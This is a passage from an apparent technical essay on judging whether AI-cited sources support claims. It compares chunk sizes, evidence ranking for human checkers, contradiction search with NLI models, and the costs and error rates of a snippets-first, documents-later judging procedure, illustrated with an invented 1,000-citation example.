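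Recall is closer to what a citation judge decides. It peaked with chunks of one or two sentences in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and citation volume where these were common enough to compare. The study therefore shows that models are imprecise when they must pick out individual sentences, but it is weaker evidence that small units leave claims unsupported. The Alberic error does happen, but the F1 gains don't show how often.

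Chunk size also changed how the models ranked. On statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, the 120-billion-parameter model came last with two-sentence chunks and first with 16-sentence chunks.

### Passages short enough for a reader to check

Larger units create more work for people. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, cite an earlier user study in which pointing to the evidence cut fact-checking work by up to half, and single sentences were the most efficient unit. In their own user study, people checked answers faster and more accurately when they could see the supporting sentences.

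In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) try to avoid choosing between a short extract and a complete one by ranking all the candidate sentences, so that readers can stop when they have enough. For example, to check the claim that the album *Telos* is by a band formed in New York City, a reader needs one sentence that identifies the band as Forevermore and another that states that it formed in Indianapolis. A good ranking puts those two first and repetitive sentences lower down. In a user study, people with ranked evidence read fewer sentences and gave more accurate verdicts than people with a fixed selection.

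Stopping early is risky when a later passage in a document qualifies or withdraws an earlier claim. A reader of the relapse paper could stop at the sentence reporting half as many relapses, because it seems to settle the matter. The benchmark doesn't test this risk because its sets of evidence don't contradict one another.

A system can give the judge the whole paragraph and show the reader the same paragraph with the key sentence highlighted. The reader can then check that sentence quickly and read the surrounding text if something seems odd.

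### Searching for text that limits the claim

None of these remedies reliably captures an exception two pages away. To find one, a system has to search for opposing text as well as supporting text, as one of the simpler methods tested by Alt and colleagues does. An NLI model scores every sentence for entailment and for contradiction, and the software takes the top two from each list. The model then processes all four together, once with the supporting pair first and once with the contradicting pair first, and the results are averaged. Alt and colleagues use this method to decide which list to show a reader, but a citation judge could use it too.

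In the relapse paper, the chunks about the early trial and the new trial's design have the highest entailment scores, while the chunks containing the new result and the paper's conclusion have the highest contradiction scores. A judge that read all four together would have enough evidence to reject the claim, but the highest-score rule ignores the result and the conclusion.

A contradiction search can still miss a sentence that limits a claim without contradicting it. "All participants had diabetes" doesn't contradict a recommendation for everyone, but it may show that the recommendation is too broad. The system therefore also needs to search for populations, dates, exceptions and corrections. A judge also learns little from "the earlier result does not hold" without knowing which result it refers to. Choosing each new passage in light of those already selected may help. Alt and colleagues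 found this approach generally better for evidence that has to be combined.

The extra computation is modest if a small model scores the chunks and the main judge reads only a few of them. The system still needs the full text, so this remedy can't help with a source it can't open.

### Snippets first, documents when necessary

Judging every snippet and opening only some of the documents also saves money. The system by Sadeghi and colleagues does this with abstracts and full papers.

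An invented example with 1,000 citations shows the effect. Each snippet has 200 tokens, each document has 10,000, and the claim and instructions together add 200. The verdicts are scaled up from the earlier paired example, which had 400 citations. The snippet judge accepts 750 citations, of which 60 have snippet-only support, and rejects 250, of which 75 have document-only support. For simplicity, the document verdicts are treated as always right. The last column is based on a person taking one minute to check a snippet and 15 to check a document.

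| Procedure | Good citations rejected | Bad citations accepted | Measured support rate | Input tokens | Time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All snippets | 75 | 60 | 75.0% | 0.40 million | 17 hours |
| All documents | 0 | 0 | 76.5% | 10.20 million | 250 hours |
| Snippets first, reopen the 250 rejected | 0 | 60 | 82.5% | 2.95 million | 79 hours |
| Same, plus a random 75 of the 750 accepted | 0 | About 54 | 81.9% before adjustment | 3.72 million | 98 hours |

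Reopening the rejected cases recovers all 75 good citations for less than a third of the cost of reading every document. But it can't detect any of the 60 bad ones, even with a better document judge, because the judge never opens their documents.

This procedure also makes the measured support rate less accurate. With snippets alone, the two kinds of error nearly cancel, and the rate is only 1.5 points too low. Reopening only the failures corrects one kind and leaves the other, so the rate becomes 6 points too high and makes the search engine look better than it is.

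To estimate the missing error, the judge also has to open some of the accepted cases. In a random sample of 75, about six (8%) would have snippet-only support. Applying that rate to all 750 accepted citations gives 60 errors and brings the support rate back to 76.5%. The estimate is rough because six failures out of 75 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 16%, or 30 to 120 bad citations.

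The judge can estimate the error rate from the sample, but this corrects only the errors in the sample. To remove all 60 errors, the judge would also have to open all 750 accepted documents, and would then process more text than if it had read only the documents from the start. A publisher with a limited budget could instead have the judge open the riskiest accepted cases, such as medical advice, contracts, and papers that discuss earlier results. It would still need a separate random sample, because the error rate among risky cases is a poor guide to the rate among the rest.

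The two-step procedure is hardly worth using when documents are short. The median English news article in the RAGTIME test, for example, has roughly 600 tokens. At that length, reading all 1,000 documents takes 0.8 million tokens, while reading snippets first and then opening the documents for the 250 failures takes 0.6 million. This saves only a quarter of the tokens, and the 60 bad citations still pass.
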